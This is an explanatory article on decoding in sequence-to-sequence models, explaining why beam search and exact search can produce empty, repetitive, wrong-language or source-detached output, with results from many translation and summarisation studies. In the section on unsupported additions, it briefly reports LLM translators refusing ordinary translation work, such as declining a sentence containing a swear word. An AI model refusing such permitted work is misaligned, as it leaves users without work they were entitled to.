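# Why beam search and other likelihood-maximising decoding can produce text unrelated to the input

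## How a sequence-to-sequence model chooses its output

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that takes a source sequence and assigns a probability to every possible output text for it. In machine translation, the standard case, the source is a sentence in one language and the outputs are texts in another. The same kind of model can also transcribe recordings and summarise articles. A separate procedure, called the decoding method, picks one output. Translation systems usually use beam search, which looks for an output with high probability under the model.

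A more thorough search usually gives better text up to a point, beyond which the text can get worse. It may be empty, copy the source, fall back on a stock phrase, or read fluently but have nothing to do with the source. Many papers call this last kind a hallucination; "detached output" is a narrower term. Beam search still mostly works. Detached outputs are rare when the source resembles the training data, and in translation beam search beats a plain random draw from the same model by a wide margin.

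### The probability of an output

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens. One special token marks the end of the output.

Write x for the source, y for the output, y_t for its t-th token and y_<t for the prefix, meaning everything before that token. At each step the network gives every token in the vocabulary a probability that depends on the source and the prefix. Multiplying these probabilities along an output gives the probability of the whole, its likelihood. Because the product of many fractions soon becomes tiny, people work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

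log P(y|x) = Σ_t log P(y_t | y_<t, x)

Every term in the sum is negative, so each further token lowers the score. An output of twenty tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of only 0.12. The network's last layer never produces a probability of exactly zero, so every string of tokens, including nonsense, has some small probability.

The formula applies to both encoder-decoder and decoder-only models. An encoder-decoder model processes the source with one part of the network and generates the output with another. A decoder-only model, the design of most large language models (LLMs), receives the source in its prompt and generates the output as a continuation of that prompt.

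### Training on correct prefixes

Developers train these models on sources paired with human-written outputs, called references. In maximum-likelihood training, they adjust the network's weights to make the references as probable as possible. The factorisation splits this task into one prediction per token. For each prediction, the network receives the correct prefix from the reference, even if it would have produced a different one. Many papers, including *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation* (2020), call this teacher forcing. In use, the model has no reference and continues its own prefix, including any mistakes. This mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias.

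Maximum likelihood training rewards a model for matching how often people write each output. If translators open a certain sentence with one word 60% of the time, the ideal model gives that word a probability of 0.6. As Aboulalaâ puts it, "High probability therefore means typical, not correct". The training objective also doesn't refer to the decoding method or separately require the highest-ranked output to be good.

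### Four ways to pick a text

The most probable output is called the mode, and searching for it is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding. Checking every candidate is infeasible. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) point out in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* that, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible outputs of up to twenty tokens than atoms in the observable universe.

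Greedy search takes the most probable token at each step and never goes back. Beam search hedges by carrying k prefixes at once, where k is the beam size. It runs as follows:

1. Start with one empty prefix whose score is zero.
2. Extend each unfinished prefix by every token in the vocabulary, adding that token's log-probability to the score. Five prefixes and 32,000 tokens make 160,000 candidates.
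3. Keep the k candidates with the highest scores and drop the rest for good. A candidate that already ends in the end token stays as it is and competes at its final score.
4. If the best candidate on the beam is a finished one, return it. Otherwise repeat from step 2.

None of the surviving unfinished candidates could still beat the winner if the search continued, because scores only fall as texts grow. Other implementations wait until all k candidates have ended. Gachot, Allgeuer and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalized Formalism of Auto-Regressive Decoding for Speech Processing*, note that "beam search" now covers many variants, which differ mainly in when they stop, and warn that papers may not report such details. With k = 1, the procedure is greedy search.

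Exact search is guaranteed to find the mode. Stahlberg and Byrne made it feasible by using the fact that an output's score can only fall as it gets longer. They first run beam search and record the score of its output. Then they explore prefixes depth-first, following each one to its end before trying the next, and abandon any prefix whose score drops below that of the best finished output so far. When no prefixes remain, the best finished output is the mode. The method is too slow for a working translation service, but it lets researchers see what beam search missed.

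Random sampling draws an output from the model's distribution instead of searching for the most probable one. In its pure form, ancestral sampling, the program draws each token at random according to its probability given the tokens before it, so each whole output appears with exactly the probability the model assigns it. The weakness is the long tail of unlikely tokens. If implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, Aboulalaâ's illustrative figure, a twenty-token sentence has a 46% chance of containing at least one, and every later token is conditioned on it. Practical systems therefore trim the tail. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. Lowering the temperature, a setting that sharpens the distribution, makes rare tokens rarer without removing them.

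### A worked example

Suppose a model produces two-word outputs whose first word is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A has ten equally likely continuations, so each output that starts with A has probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. One continuation of B has probability 0.9, so that output has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The other continuations of B have a combined probability of 0.04.

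Greedy search picks A, because 0.6 is higher than 0.4, and ends with an output of probability 0.06. Beam search with a beam of two keeps both first words, compares all their continuations at the second step and returns the B output, which has probability 0.36. Exact search confirms that this output is the mode. It starts with 0.36 as its lower bound and has to explore A, whose probability of 0.6 is above the bound, but all ten outputs that begin with A fall below it. About 60% of random samples begin with A, and about 36% are the mode.

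So the most probable output begins with B, although most of the probability is on outputs that begin with A. The ten A outputs might be ten phrasings of the same sentence, but a search for the single most probable output compares their probabilities individually instead of adding them together.

When texts are long, a random sample is almost never the mode. Aboulalaâ compares this to tossing a coin that comes up heads nine times in ten. The most probable sequence is all heads, but in a hundred tosses it occurs only about once in 38,000 tries.

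Beam search usually finds a more probable output than greedy search, as it does in the example, but this is not guaranteed. Hugging Face's *How to generate text*, a tutorial from the company behind a popular software library for language models, wrongly states that it always does. Suppose that, in the example, A's best continuation instead has probability 0.25 and B has two continuations at 0.5 each. The best A prefix then scores 0.15 and the two B prefixes score 0.20 each, so a beam of two drops A. If the A prefix has a nearly certain next token while each B prefix has ten equally likely ones, greedy search ends with an output of probability about 0.15 and beam search with one of 0.02.

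### Search errors and model errors

A search error occurs when the search misses the model's most probable output, as greedy search does in the A/B example. A model error occurs when the model gives a worse output a higher probability than a better one. If the right translation is one of the ten that start with A, the model is in error, and a beam of two exposes this by finding the most probable output. Greedy search would at least have produced something beginning with the right word, so a search error can hide a model error.

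Search errors are common in real systems. Stahlberg and Byrne ran exact search with a Transformer, the now standard network design, on all 2,169 sentences of an English–German test set. Greedy search missed the mode for 73.6% of them and a beam of 10 for 57.7%. Widening the beam to 100 made decoding ten times slower and reduced the figure only to 53.6%. The mode that beam search missed was often the empty output, and in those cases the search error gave users a better result.

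Some search errors make the output worse, so whether a wider beam helps depends on the outputs it finds. The developers of a translation service for Nawatl, an Indigenous language of Mexico, found that it cut off certain long words in the middle. *Unfragmenting Nawatl NMT* (2026) traces the fault to narrow beams, in which a truncated word could finish early and be chosen before the full form's score caught up. Raising the beam size from 4 to 8 eliminated every such case on the developers' test set of short inputs.

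### Measuring the quality of an output

Most of the older experiments use BLEU, which counts how many of an output's short word sequences also occur in a human reference and penalises outputs that are too short. Papers usually report it on a scale from 0 to 100. In human adequacy ratings, a rater judges how much of the source's meaning the output preserves.

Adequacy is a more direct test for detached outputs than fluency, because a rater who judges only fluency may give a detached output full marks. BLEU gives such an output a low score, but it can also give a low score to a correct translation in unexpected words. Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, so a handful of detached sentences among thousands barely changes the result. Newer measures such as COMET use a neural network to compare meaning, and they agree better with human judgement. However, in *Assessing the Impact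 of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) considered them unreliable for languages with little data and instead used chrF++, which counts overlapping strings of characters.

Human judgement also varies with the procedure. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), professional translators marked individual errors and caught 90% of those in an earlier annotation from WMT, the field's yearly competition. The earlier annotators had caught only 21% of the errors the professionals found. Two automatic detectors, one using the older model GPT-4o, caught between 33% and 44%. Error counts from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

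### Where beam search remains in use

How well beam search works depends heavily on the task. In *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022) tested the same decoding methods on several tasks. They translated with a strong German–English system and generated stories with a version of GPT-2 they had fine-tuned on writing prompts. They also counted how many stories ended by repeating one phrase until the text stopped.

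| Decoding method | BLEU, German to English | Stories that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 40.1 | 98.5% |
| Beam search, k = 5 | 41.0 | 90.7% |
| Beam search, k = 10 | 41.2 | 88.0% |
| Top-p sampling | 29.4 | 5.7% |
| Top-k sampling | 27.6 | 0.5% |
| Ancestral sampling | 17.4 | 0.1% |

The ranking of decoding methods nearly reverses between the two columns. A source sentence largely determines what its translation should say, while many different stories can follow from the same prompt. Summarisation behaved more like translation, with human raters placing beam search well ahead of ancestral sampling and even ahead of the human-written summaries.

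Beam search was still widely used in 2026. Gachot and colleagues describe it as the expected method in speech recognition, speech translation and grammar correction, and as the reference method in machine translation. Beam sizes of about 4 to 10 are still the most common in production translation systems, according to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026). The best size within that range varies. For Tangkhul, a language of northeast India, *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul--English* (2026) uses a beam of 4, because wider beams added little quality and running time grew almost in proportion to beam size. Hirak and colleagues translated from English into 124 languages with NLLB-200, a large encoder-decoder model, and found that roughly half of the languages benefited from a beam of 7, the widest they tried. In summarisation,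 *BLooP* (2026) applies beam search to LLMs and reports lower scores for top-p and other sampling methods.

Aboulalaâ writes that chat and creative-writing systems have largely replaced beam search with sampling, and that the big commercial ones use top-p sampling by default. Greedy search is still widely used, according to Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Tokens*, who mention Google's report on its Gemini models as an example.

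The best translation systems for well-resourced languages are now often LLMs. Researchers may sample many candidates from them and let a quality measure pick one, as in *Ladders in Chaos* (2026). *When is more search useful?* (2026) samples up to 1,024 candidates per sentence and selects among them either with a quality measure or by minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which favours the candidate most similar to the rest. The computation required limits the use of such methods. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) tried MBR with 32 samples for live speech translation. With its LLMs, MBR gave about the same quality as greedy search but took much more computation, and the final system does not use it.

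## What happens to the output as the search improves

A more thorough search can make the output worse in several ways, which many papers group under one name. Most of the degraded outputs are still related to the source.

### Kinds of failure

In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022), Guerreiro, Voita and Martins asked professional translators to label 3,415 German–English machine translations, most of which automatic checks had marked as suspicious. They use "hallucination" only for content detached from the source. Fully detached outputs retain nothing of the source, as when a German sentence inviting guests to go up to their rooms, open the windows and breathe deeply was translated as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Strongly detached outputs retain some trace of the source. For example, a complaint about ticket prices on Stockholm's buses and underground became a sentence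 about a hotel in the centre of Stockholm.

They also include oscillatory outputs, which repeat a phrase, as in "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." Missing content and mistranslated names count as ordinary errors, because the output is still an attempt to translate the source. Adding the other failures that researchers report gives a longer list:

| Failure | What the user sees | Relation to the source |
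|---|---|---|
| Fully detached | Fluent text about something else | None |
| Strongly detached | Fluent text that shares a word or topic | Slight |
| Repetitive (oscillatory) | One phrase over and over | Varies with the phrase |
| Empty or cut short | Nothing, or far too little | Content is missing, not invented |
| Copied | The source itself, untranslated | Complete |
| Generic | A stock reply such as "I don't know" | Weak, since it would fit many sources |
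| Wrong language | A translation into a language nobody asked for | Usually close |

An output is strictly unrelated to the input only if it is fully detached or repeats a phrase that has no basis in the source. A stock phrase is detached if it doesn't fit the source, and otherwise just dull. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, reused the labelled translations and found the sentence about the friendly staff 104 times. They thought the data looked synthetic, but Guerreiro and colleagues describe the translations as a real system's output on text it had not seen in training.

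The meaning of "hallucination" has also changed. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), it first referred to translations unrelated to the source. Researchers in summarisation then applied it to any statement the document doesn't support, even a true one, and many people now use it for any false statement by a language model. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) counts untranslated passages and needless repetition as "faithfulness hallucination". A reported hallucination rate may therefore include few or no outputs unrelated to the source.

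### Wider beams and unfamiliar input

*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) reported that wide beams make translations worse and, in a separate experiment, that unfamiliar input can produce translations unrelated to it.

The beam-size experiment used existing systems for eight language pairs to translate news text. The best beam size ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian, and in almost every case quality fell beyond that size. Dividing each output's score by its length moved the best size to between 30 and 50 for nearly all pairs and improved the best result for five of the eight. Quality still fell with wider beams, mainly because the translations became shorter. *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017) describes the same pattern. A well-tuned beam search gained more than one BLEU point,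 but very large beams gave worse results than moderate ones.

In the other experiment, Koehn and Knowles trained separate German–English systems on legal texts, medical documents, software texts, the Koran and film subtitles, and tested each on all five. The medical system scored 39.4 BLEU on medical text and 3.9 on legal text. An older phrase-based system trained on the same medical data scored 10.2 on the legal text. Given the German for "Look around you" from a subtitle file, the software system produced "Switches to paused" and the Koran system "Take heed of your own souls". The phrase-based medical system produced "Schaue by dich around", which is also useless, but any reader can see that it is a failed translation.

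Too little training data had a similar effect. An English–Spanish system trained on about 0.4 million words translated a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election into a Spanish phrase meaning "a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination".

These systems used ordinary beam search, and Koehn and Knowles didn't vary the beam size on unfamiliar input, so their paper doesn't show whether a wider beam produces more outputs unrelated to the input. Wang and Sennrich studied that question in 2020 by counting such outputs at different beam sizes.

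### What exact search finds

Stahlberg and Byrne used the exact search described earlier, which finds the model's most likely output. Their program tries the end token first at each prefix, so it scores the empty output at the start. This often gives it a higher bound and lets it discard more prefixes.

On the 2,169 English–German sentences, greedy search scored 29.3 BLEU, beam search with a beam of 10 scored 30.3 and exact search scored 2.1. The mode, which is the model's most probable output, was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. Beam search never returned an empty output, so these sentences make up most of the 57.7% for which it missed the mode. When the mode was not empty, beam search missed it only about one time in eight.

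Other networks had the same problem. The mode was empty for 47.7% of the sentences with an older recurrent network and for 41.2% with a convolutional one. The figure fell to 25.8% with a larger Transformer, which also translated better. Long sentences were affected most. With the standard Transformer, the mode was empty for almost every source sentence of more than 40 tokens.

Stahlberg and Byrne then ruled out empty outputs by requiring every output to be longer than a quarter of the source. Many of the new modes were still too short, at only 0.3 to 0.5 times the length of the source.

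Stahlberg and Byrne also searched for the most probable output of a given length. This takes much more computing, so they gave up on any sentence that needed more than a day on one processor. The comparison covers 48.3% of the test set, probably the easier part, since beam search with a beam of 10 scored 37.0 BLEU on it. Exact search restricted to the length of the beam search output also scored 37.0. It scored 37.9 when restricted to the length of the human reference, which a real system would not know.

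The last set of runs used length normalisation, which divides an output's log-probability by its length. A longer output can then score higher than its own prefix, so the usual reason for abandoning a prefix no longer holds. Stahlberg and Byrne therefore kept a separate bound for each length, starting from the beam output's average score per token. Their search finds the best output of each length and returns the one with the highest average score per token.

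| Search | BLEU, plain score | BLEU, score divided by length |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, k = 10 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
| Beam search, k = 30 | 36.7 | 36.3 |
| Exact search | 27.2 | 36.4 |

Stahlberg and Byrne report that exact search with length normalisation still scores below the best beam result, and conclude that normalisation does not fix the underlying fault in the model. That may be right, but the remaining gap is 0.6 points, against 9.8 without normalisation. On these sentences, nearly all the loss from exact search came from output length. A few outputs unrelated to the input might not show up in an average like this, but there is no sign that they were common.

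### High likelihood at a fixed length

Length can't explain every case. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) had the language model GPT-2 continue news articles from their first 20 words and made every continuation exactly 30 tokens long. They selected 100 continuations with widely different likelihoods and asked crowdworkers to rate them.

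Ratings rose with likelihood up to a log-probability of about −58, an average probability of 0.14 per token, and then fell. Zhang and colleagues call this decline the "likelihood trap". For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons' start to the 2015 season, a continuation with a log-probability of −74 read like ordinary sports reporting, while one at −14 finished the sentence and then repeated the prompt word for word. Fewer than 0.5% of random samples had a likelihood above the turning point, so sampling seldom produces text in that range, whereas a search for the most probable text leads directly to it.

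Keeping likelihood below the turning point was not enough to produce good text. Zhang and colleagues built a sampler that rejected everything above that point and favoured the more probable texts among the rest, but raters preferred the output of ordinary sampling methods. In another test, the researchers paired texts of equal likelihood, and raters preferred those sampled at a temperature of 0.7 to plain random samples. The total likelihood of a text therefore doesn't capture everything that matters to readers.

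The ratings are noisy because such short passages are hard to judge and the raters agreed only weakly. GPT-2 was also continuing text rather than translating it, so the result may not apply directly to translation. The text with the highest likelihood failed by being repetitive, and text that copies its prompt is still related to it.

### Wrong-language output

In multilingual translation, a wider beam can lead to output in the wrong language. Yang, Lee and Tadepalli (2024), in *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation*, trained one model on English and ten other languages. They then tested it on language pairs that were not in its training data, such as German to French.

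| Beam size, German to French | BLEU | Output in the wrong language |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.3 | 23.1% |
| 10 | 16.1 | 31.7% |
| 20 | 14.3 | 41.4% |

Across twelve translation directions, the average share of output in the wrong language rose from 22.9% with a beam of 5 to 31.3% with a beam of 20. The share rose from 39.9% to 62.7% for French to German, but stayed at about 2% for Estonian to Romanian.

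Almost all of these outputs were in either English or the source language. The source-language ones were mostly copies of the input, which other researchers attribute to the training data. The English ones were in the wrong language, but they did translate the source. When the model was supposed to translate French into German, its English outputs closely resembled what it produced when asked for English. They were somewhat worse, scoring 26.9 BLEU against human English translations, compared with 34.9 for the requested English.

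Yang and colleagues followed the search step by step on a French sentence meaning "We now have an excellent relationship". The first English word had a log-probability of −3.58, or a probability of about 3%, but each later English word was highly probable. A beam of 5 dropped the English candidate after a few steps and returned the German translation. A beam of 20 kept the English candidate, which ranked first by the seventh step and won. Its final score was higher than that of the German translation, so the narrow beam had made a search error that hid a model error. The scoring already included a length penalty, and the English sentence won because its later words were highly probable.

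Yang and colleagues changed the decoder by adding a score from a separate program that recognises languages. This cut the average share of wrong-language output from 22.9% to 7.7% and raised BLEU by 1.1 points, without any retraining.

### Low probability as a warning sign

Guerreiro and colleagues found that detached translations had low likelihoods, whereas one might expect high ones if searching for high likelihood produced detached text. They trained a German–English Transformer and used it to translate about 1.3 million clean sentences it had not seen. They then used several automatic detectors to select suspicious translations for human labelling. Even in this selection, 60% of the translations were correct and only 294 were hallucinations, of which 118 were fully detached, 90 strongly detached and 86 oscillatory.

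The best detector that needed no human reference was the model's own log-probability, averaged over the output tokens. It worked about as well as COMET, which uses a reference. A reference-free version of COMET missed most of the hallucinations. One weakness of the design is that the labellers saw only translations that at least one detector had flagged, so the data would exclude any detached output that no detector flagged.

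The finding is compatible with harm from wider beams, because a detector compares the chosen outputs for different sources, while a search compares possible outputs for the same source. Suppose the correct translation of an easy sentence has an average log-probability of −0.3 per token. For an unfamiliar sentence, the correct translation scores −1.6 and a stock phrase unrelated to the source scores −1.4. The detector rightly flags the stock phrase because −1.4 is lower than −0.3, but the search picks it because −1.4 is higher than −1.6. If a narrow beam had dropped the stock phrase early on, a wider one could keep it and produce a worse output with a better score.

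These numbers are invented, and Guerreiro and colleagues did not vary the beam size, so their data can't show how often this happens. But they found that most bad outputs were easy to replace. For each of 200 low-probability translations, they generated ten alternatives by randomly switching off parts of the network, then used the reference-free version of COMET to choose one. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the share of hallucinations fell by two-thirds. They attributed most hallucinations to "bad luck" during generation. Fully detached outputs were the hardest to repair. Switching off parts of a network also changes its probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show whether the original model assigned the better translation a higher probability.

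Low probability may be a weaker sign of translation errors in newer systems. In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) translated 1,485 Sinhala sentences into English with eight systems and a beam of 4, then checked the output with a detector they had trained on artificially corrupted translations. The rank correlation between a translation's log-probability and the share of its words that the detector flagged ranged from −0.44 for a version of mT5 to −0.10 for the smaller of two NLLB-200 models, whose output the detector flagged least often. The paper concludes that strong systems produce most of their remaining errors with high confidence.

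Obeysekara and Jayatilleke's own counts support a milder conclusion. The detector flagged 51 translations by the smaller NLLB-200 model, and 28 of these were among the 30% that the model rated least probable. About 15 would be expected by chance. With so few flagged translations, the correlation was bound to be small. The researchers also added up the log-probabilities instead of averaging them, which gives long sentences lower scores whether or not they are wrong. Nobody checked the flagged translations systematically by hand, and the detector sometimes flags harmless synonyms such as "said" for "stated".

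### Beam search against sampling in summarisation

Summarisation offers more direct evidence for beam search. In *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) generated news summaries with BART, an encoder-decoder model, using greedy search, a beam of 10 and top-p sampling. Three crowdworkers judged each of 200 summaries per method from two collections. CNN/DailyMail summaries stay close to the article, while XSum summaries are single sentences that rephrase it freely.

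On CNN/DailyMail, 98.0% of the beam-search summaries had no factual error, compared with 92.5% for greedy search and 81.5% for sampling. On XSum, the figures were 43.5% for beam search, 45.0% for greedy search and 32.0% for sampling. Wan and colleagues report a consistent trend of beam search giving the most faithful summaries. It did much better than sampling on both datasets, but better than greedy search only on CNN/DailyMail, though the difference on XSum was only three summaries.

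As the beam grew, the best candidate on it kept improving on automatic measures of faithfulness, but the most likely candidate improved only slightly. Choosing by likelihood therefore missed more faithful summaries that the wider search had found. When Wan and colleagues instead chose from the beam using a combination of faithfulness measures, the share of XSum summaries without errors rose from 43.5% to 49.5%. Another method, which completes each partial summary during the search and checks the result against the article, raised the share to 56.5%. Part of the gain came from copying more of the article's wording, which makes errors less likely but also makes the output less of a summary.

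The errors in these ratings are typically wrong or unsupported details in summaries that are still about the right article. The experiment is good evidence that random sampling introduces such details more often than beam search does, but it has little bearing on outputs that are completely unrelated to the input.

### Unsupported additions by language-model translators

LLMs tend to fail in other ways when they translate. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) compared conventional multilingual systems with ChatGPT and GPT-4 on English sentences with small disturbances such as spelling mistakes. When the GPT models failed badly, they often answered in the wrong language, added material or refused. One output was a statement that an English sentence could not be translated into Vietnamese. The researchers used the provider's default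 settings, which sample rather than search, so beam search can't have caused these failures. Sampling again from the same model corrected almost all of them.

The GPT models in that test are long out of date, but later work describes similar behaviour. Vasileva and Sim, who work for a commercial translation provider, sort the additions by how much of the output has no basis in the source. Refusals are at one extreme, such as an apology for not translating a sentence that contains a swear word. In milder cases, the model translates correctly but adds a remark such as "Translation into Italian:" before the translation. The hardest additions to spot are only a word or two long. In one example, the English source mentioned "its nuclear and ballistic missile program", and the Dutch translation specified that the programme was North Korea's. The addition is fluent and plausible, so a reader of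 the Dutch text has no reason to doubt it.

Some additions are ones a good human translator would make. One model expanded "NSW" to "New South Wales" for Italian readers and turned "Al's was around the corner" into a sentence about Al's shop. A program that flags words with no counterpart in the source will flag these additions along with the invented ones.

Vasileva and Sim tested two detectors on 197 English–Italian translations, 22 of which contained small unsupported additions. A model trained to estimate translation quality found only 4 of the 22, with no false alarms. A program that flags two or more neighbouring words without a counterpart in the source found 17, but it also flagged 59 translations that the annotators had not marked. Only three of those 59 were strictly helpful expansions. The rest included alignment mistakes and differences in phrasing, such as three Italian words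 for the English word "get". The five additions it missed were each one word long, such as "breathtaking" added to "view of the sea". The translations date from 2023, so the results are a better guide to the detectors than to current translators.

Translations completely unrelated to the source still occur for languages with very little training data. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) examines LLM translations from such languages into English. Hallucinations were common with every model for Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad. Some outputs were random, others stayed on the topic but had nothing to do with the sentence, and others translated the sentence and then added to it. Many had religious themes, and a few were built around a single key word from the source.

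## Length bias as the explanation

Exact search lowered quality mainly by returning outputs that were too short, which suggests that models score long ones too low. Each further token lowers an output's probability, so an output of twenty tokens with a probability of 0.7 each has a probability of only about 0.0008. If the end token has a probability of 0.001 at the first step, the empty output scores higher, even though the model gives a total probability of 99.9% to outputs with at least one word.

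The arithmetic shows that a small error is enough, but it doesn't explain why the model makes that error. If the training data contains no empty translations, a model that fit the data perfectly would give the empty output a probability of zero, and any real translation would score higher. The explanation is therefore incomplete without a reason why trained models assign too much probability to stopping early.

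### Local normalisation

Sequence-to-sequence models normalise locally, meaning that the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one at every step. A globally normalised model instead scores whole outputs and divides each score by the sum of the scores of all possible outputs, which usually takes too much computation to be practical.

Sountsov and Sarawagi (2016), in *Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning*, argue that local training does too little to separate long correct outputs from short wrong ones. Take a correct output of many tokens and a wrong one that ends after a single token. The gap between them is

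log P(correct) − log P(wrong) = m_L + m_R

Here m_L is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two outputs' first tokens, and m_R is the sum of the log-probabilities of the correct output's remaining tokens. Search ranks the correct output higher only if m_L + m_R is positive. The training loss compares the two outputs only through m_L. With a vocabulary of two tokens, the loss on the first token is log(1 + e^(−m_L)), which is about 0.05 when m_L is 3, so raising m_L further barely reduces the loss. But m_R is negative and falls with every token. If m_L is 3, eleven remaining tokens with a probability of 0.75 each make the total negative.

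Part of m_R arises because an input can have many good answers, not because the model is poorly trained. For example, a model that divides the probability among the good answers to "How are you?" must give each one a small share.

Sountsov and Sarawagi tested the argument on chat models trained on Reddit comments and film subtitles by examining the wrong replies produced with a beam of 15. In 27% of the Reddit errors and 21% of the subtitle errors, the model gave the right reply a higher score at the token where the two replies diverged but a lower score overall. Search rarely caused the errors, since the right reply had the lower total score in over 98% of them. Wider beams improved accuracy on short replies but reduced it on replies of more than four tokens.

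Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, trace the problem to label bias, a weakness of older models that label a sequence one item at a time. In their example, a model translates the French "un hélicoptère" word by word and must choose between "a" and "an" when it has read only "un". Suppose it gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and "an" 0.4. The next French word could become "helicopter", "chopper" or "whirlybird" after "a", but only "autogyro" after "an". If the first three are equally likely, each phrase starting with "a" gets 0.2, while "an autogyro" keeps the full 0.4 and scores highest. The probabilities of the words that can follow "an" must add up to one, so the model can't lower the total probability of phrases starting with "an" after the second French word shows that "an" was a poor choice.

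The end token is the extreme case because nothing follows it, so the score of a finished translation can no longer fall. For a sentence about British women winning Olympic gold in rowing, Murray and Chiang's model gave the empty translation a log-probability of −10.1, or a probability of about 1 in 24,000. This ranked 622nd among the candidates at the first step, so a beam of 10 drops the empty translation immediately, but a beam of 1,000 keeps it. By the third step, the correct translation had a lower score than the empty one.

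### Whether label bias applies

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, object that label bias in the strict sense requires a model that can't see its whole input. Simultaneous translation has this problem because it begins before the speaker has finished. A standard translation model reads the entire source first, so it can give "an" a low probability from the start if the source contains "hélicoptère". Sountsov and Sarawagi make the same point about their own models. Murray and Chiang acknowledge the difference but argue that a model can still misjudge a prefix, and they expect this to happen more with less training data. Their results are mixed. When they widened the beam from 10 to 150, BLEU fell by 2.4 points with all their Russian–English data, 3.6 with half of it and 1.9 with a tenth.

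Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2019), in *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization*, compared the two kinds of model on grammatical tagging. When the models saw only the words up to the current one, the globally normalised model was 85.5% accurate and the locally normalised model 83.4%. When the models saw the whole sentence, the advantage disappeared (92.6% against 92.8%), as we would expect from Eikema and Aziz's objection.

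In German–English translation, however, the global model scored 29.3 BLEU and the local model 27.7, although both saw the whole source. The global model's outputs were 96% as long as the references, compared with 92% for the local model. Goyal and colleagues suggest that local normalisation makes it harder to train a model to work well with beam search. But the result depends heavily on the starting weights. With different starting weights, the local model scored 29.3 and the global model 26.2.

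If a locally normalised model assigns too much probability to the end token early on, no later step can correct the error. *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that the end token's probabilities were severely miscalibrated, and that better calibration reduced the drop in translation quality from wider beams.

Eikema and Aziz found that random samples from the model were about as long as the references, so the model's distribution does not favour short translations overall. Beam search outputs were usually shorter. For between 7% and 29% of the held-out sentences, depending on the language pair, at least one of 1,000 samples was empty, and typically only one was. The long outputs together have roughly the right probability, but it is spread over so many of them that a single empty output can be more probable than any one of them.

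### Why wider beams stop sooner

In *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*, Yang, Huang and Ma (2018) give two reasons why outputs get shorter as the beam grows. First, a larger beam keeps more candidates at each step, so an unlikely end token can rank among them at an earlier step. In their Chinese–English system, the first, second and third finished candidates all appeared earlier as the beam widened. Second, the search tends to choose the shortest finished candidate, because shorter candidates usually score higher.

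BLEU exaggerates the harm somewhat, because it multiplies the score by a brevity penalty. Outputs at 75% of the reference length lose 28% of their score, however well their words match the reference. But Yang and colleagues point out that a translation this short must have left something out, and Murray and Chiang saw the same decline with METEOR, another measure of overlap with a reference.

### Label smoothing

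One source of the excess probability is label smoothing, a standard training technique meant to prevent overconfidence. Instead of training the model towards a probability of 1 for the correct token, developers take away a small share α, usually 0.1, and spread it evenly over the vocabulary of V tokens. If q is the true probability of a token, the model learns

p = (1 − α)q + α/V

*The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding* (Liang, Wang and Cao, 2022) shows how label smoothing affects the probability of whole outputs. For likely tokens the α/V term is negligible, so smoothing changes each token's log-probability by log(0.9), or about −0.105. The empty output always has a probability of at least α/V. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the empty output is therefore more probable than any translation longer than 121 tokens, even one whose tokens would all have probability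 1 without smoothing.

Liang and colleagues trained models with and without smoothing and decoded without any length correction:

| BLEU, English to | Smoothing, k = 4 | Smoothing, k = 200 | No smoothing, k = 4 | No smoothing, k = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 24.5 | 23.4 | 24.2 | 23.4 |
| German | 40.0 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 38.2 |
| French | 39.1 | 35.6 | 38.9 | 35.5 |
| Chinese | 29.5 | 23.7 | 28.6 | 24.8 |

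Smoothing increased the drop in scores from the wide beam in all four languages, but most of the drop remained without it. Liang and colleagues also tried to undo the smoothing at decoding time by subtracting a constant from every probability, setting negative results to zero and rescaling the rest. The theoretically correct constant, α/V, raised the German score at a beam of 200 from 37.2 to 38.0, and a constant a thousand times larger raised it to 39.3. The larger constant discards every token with a probability below about 0.3%, which would normally include an end token at the first step.

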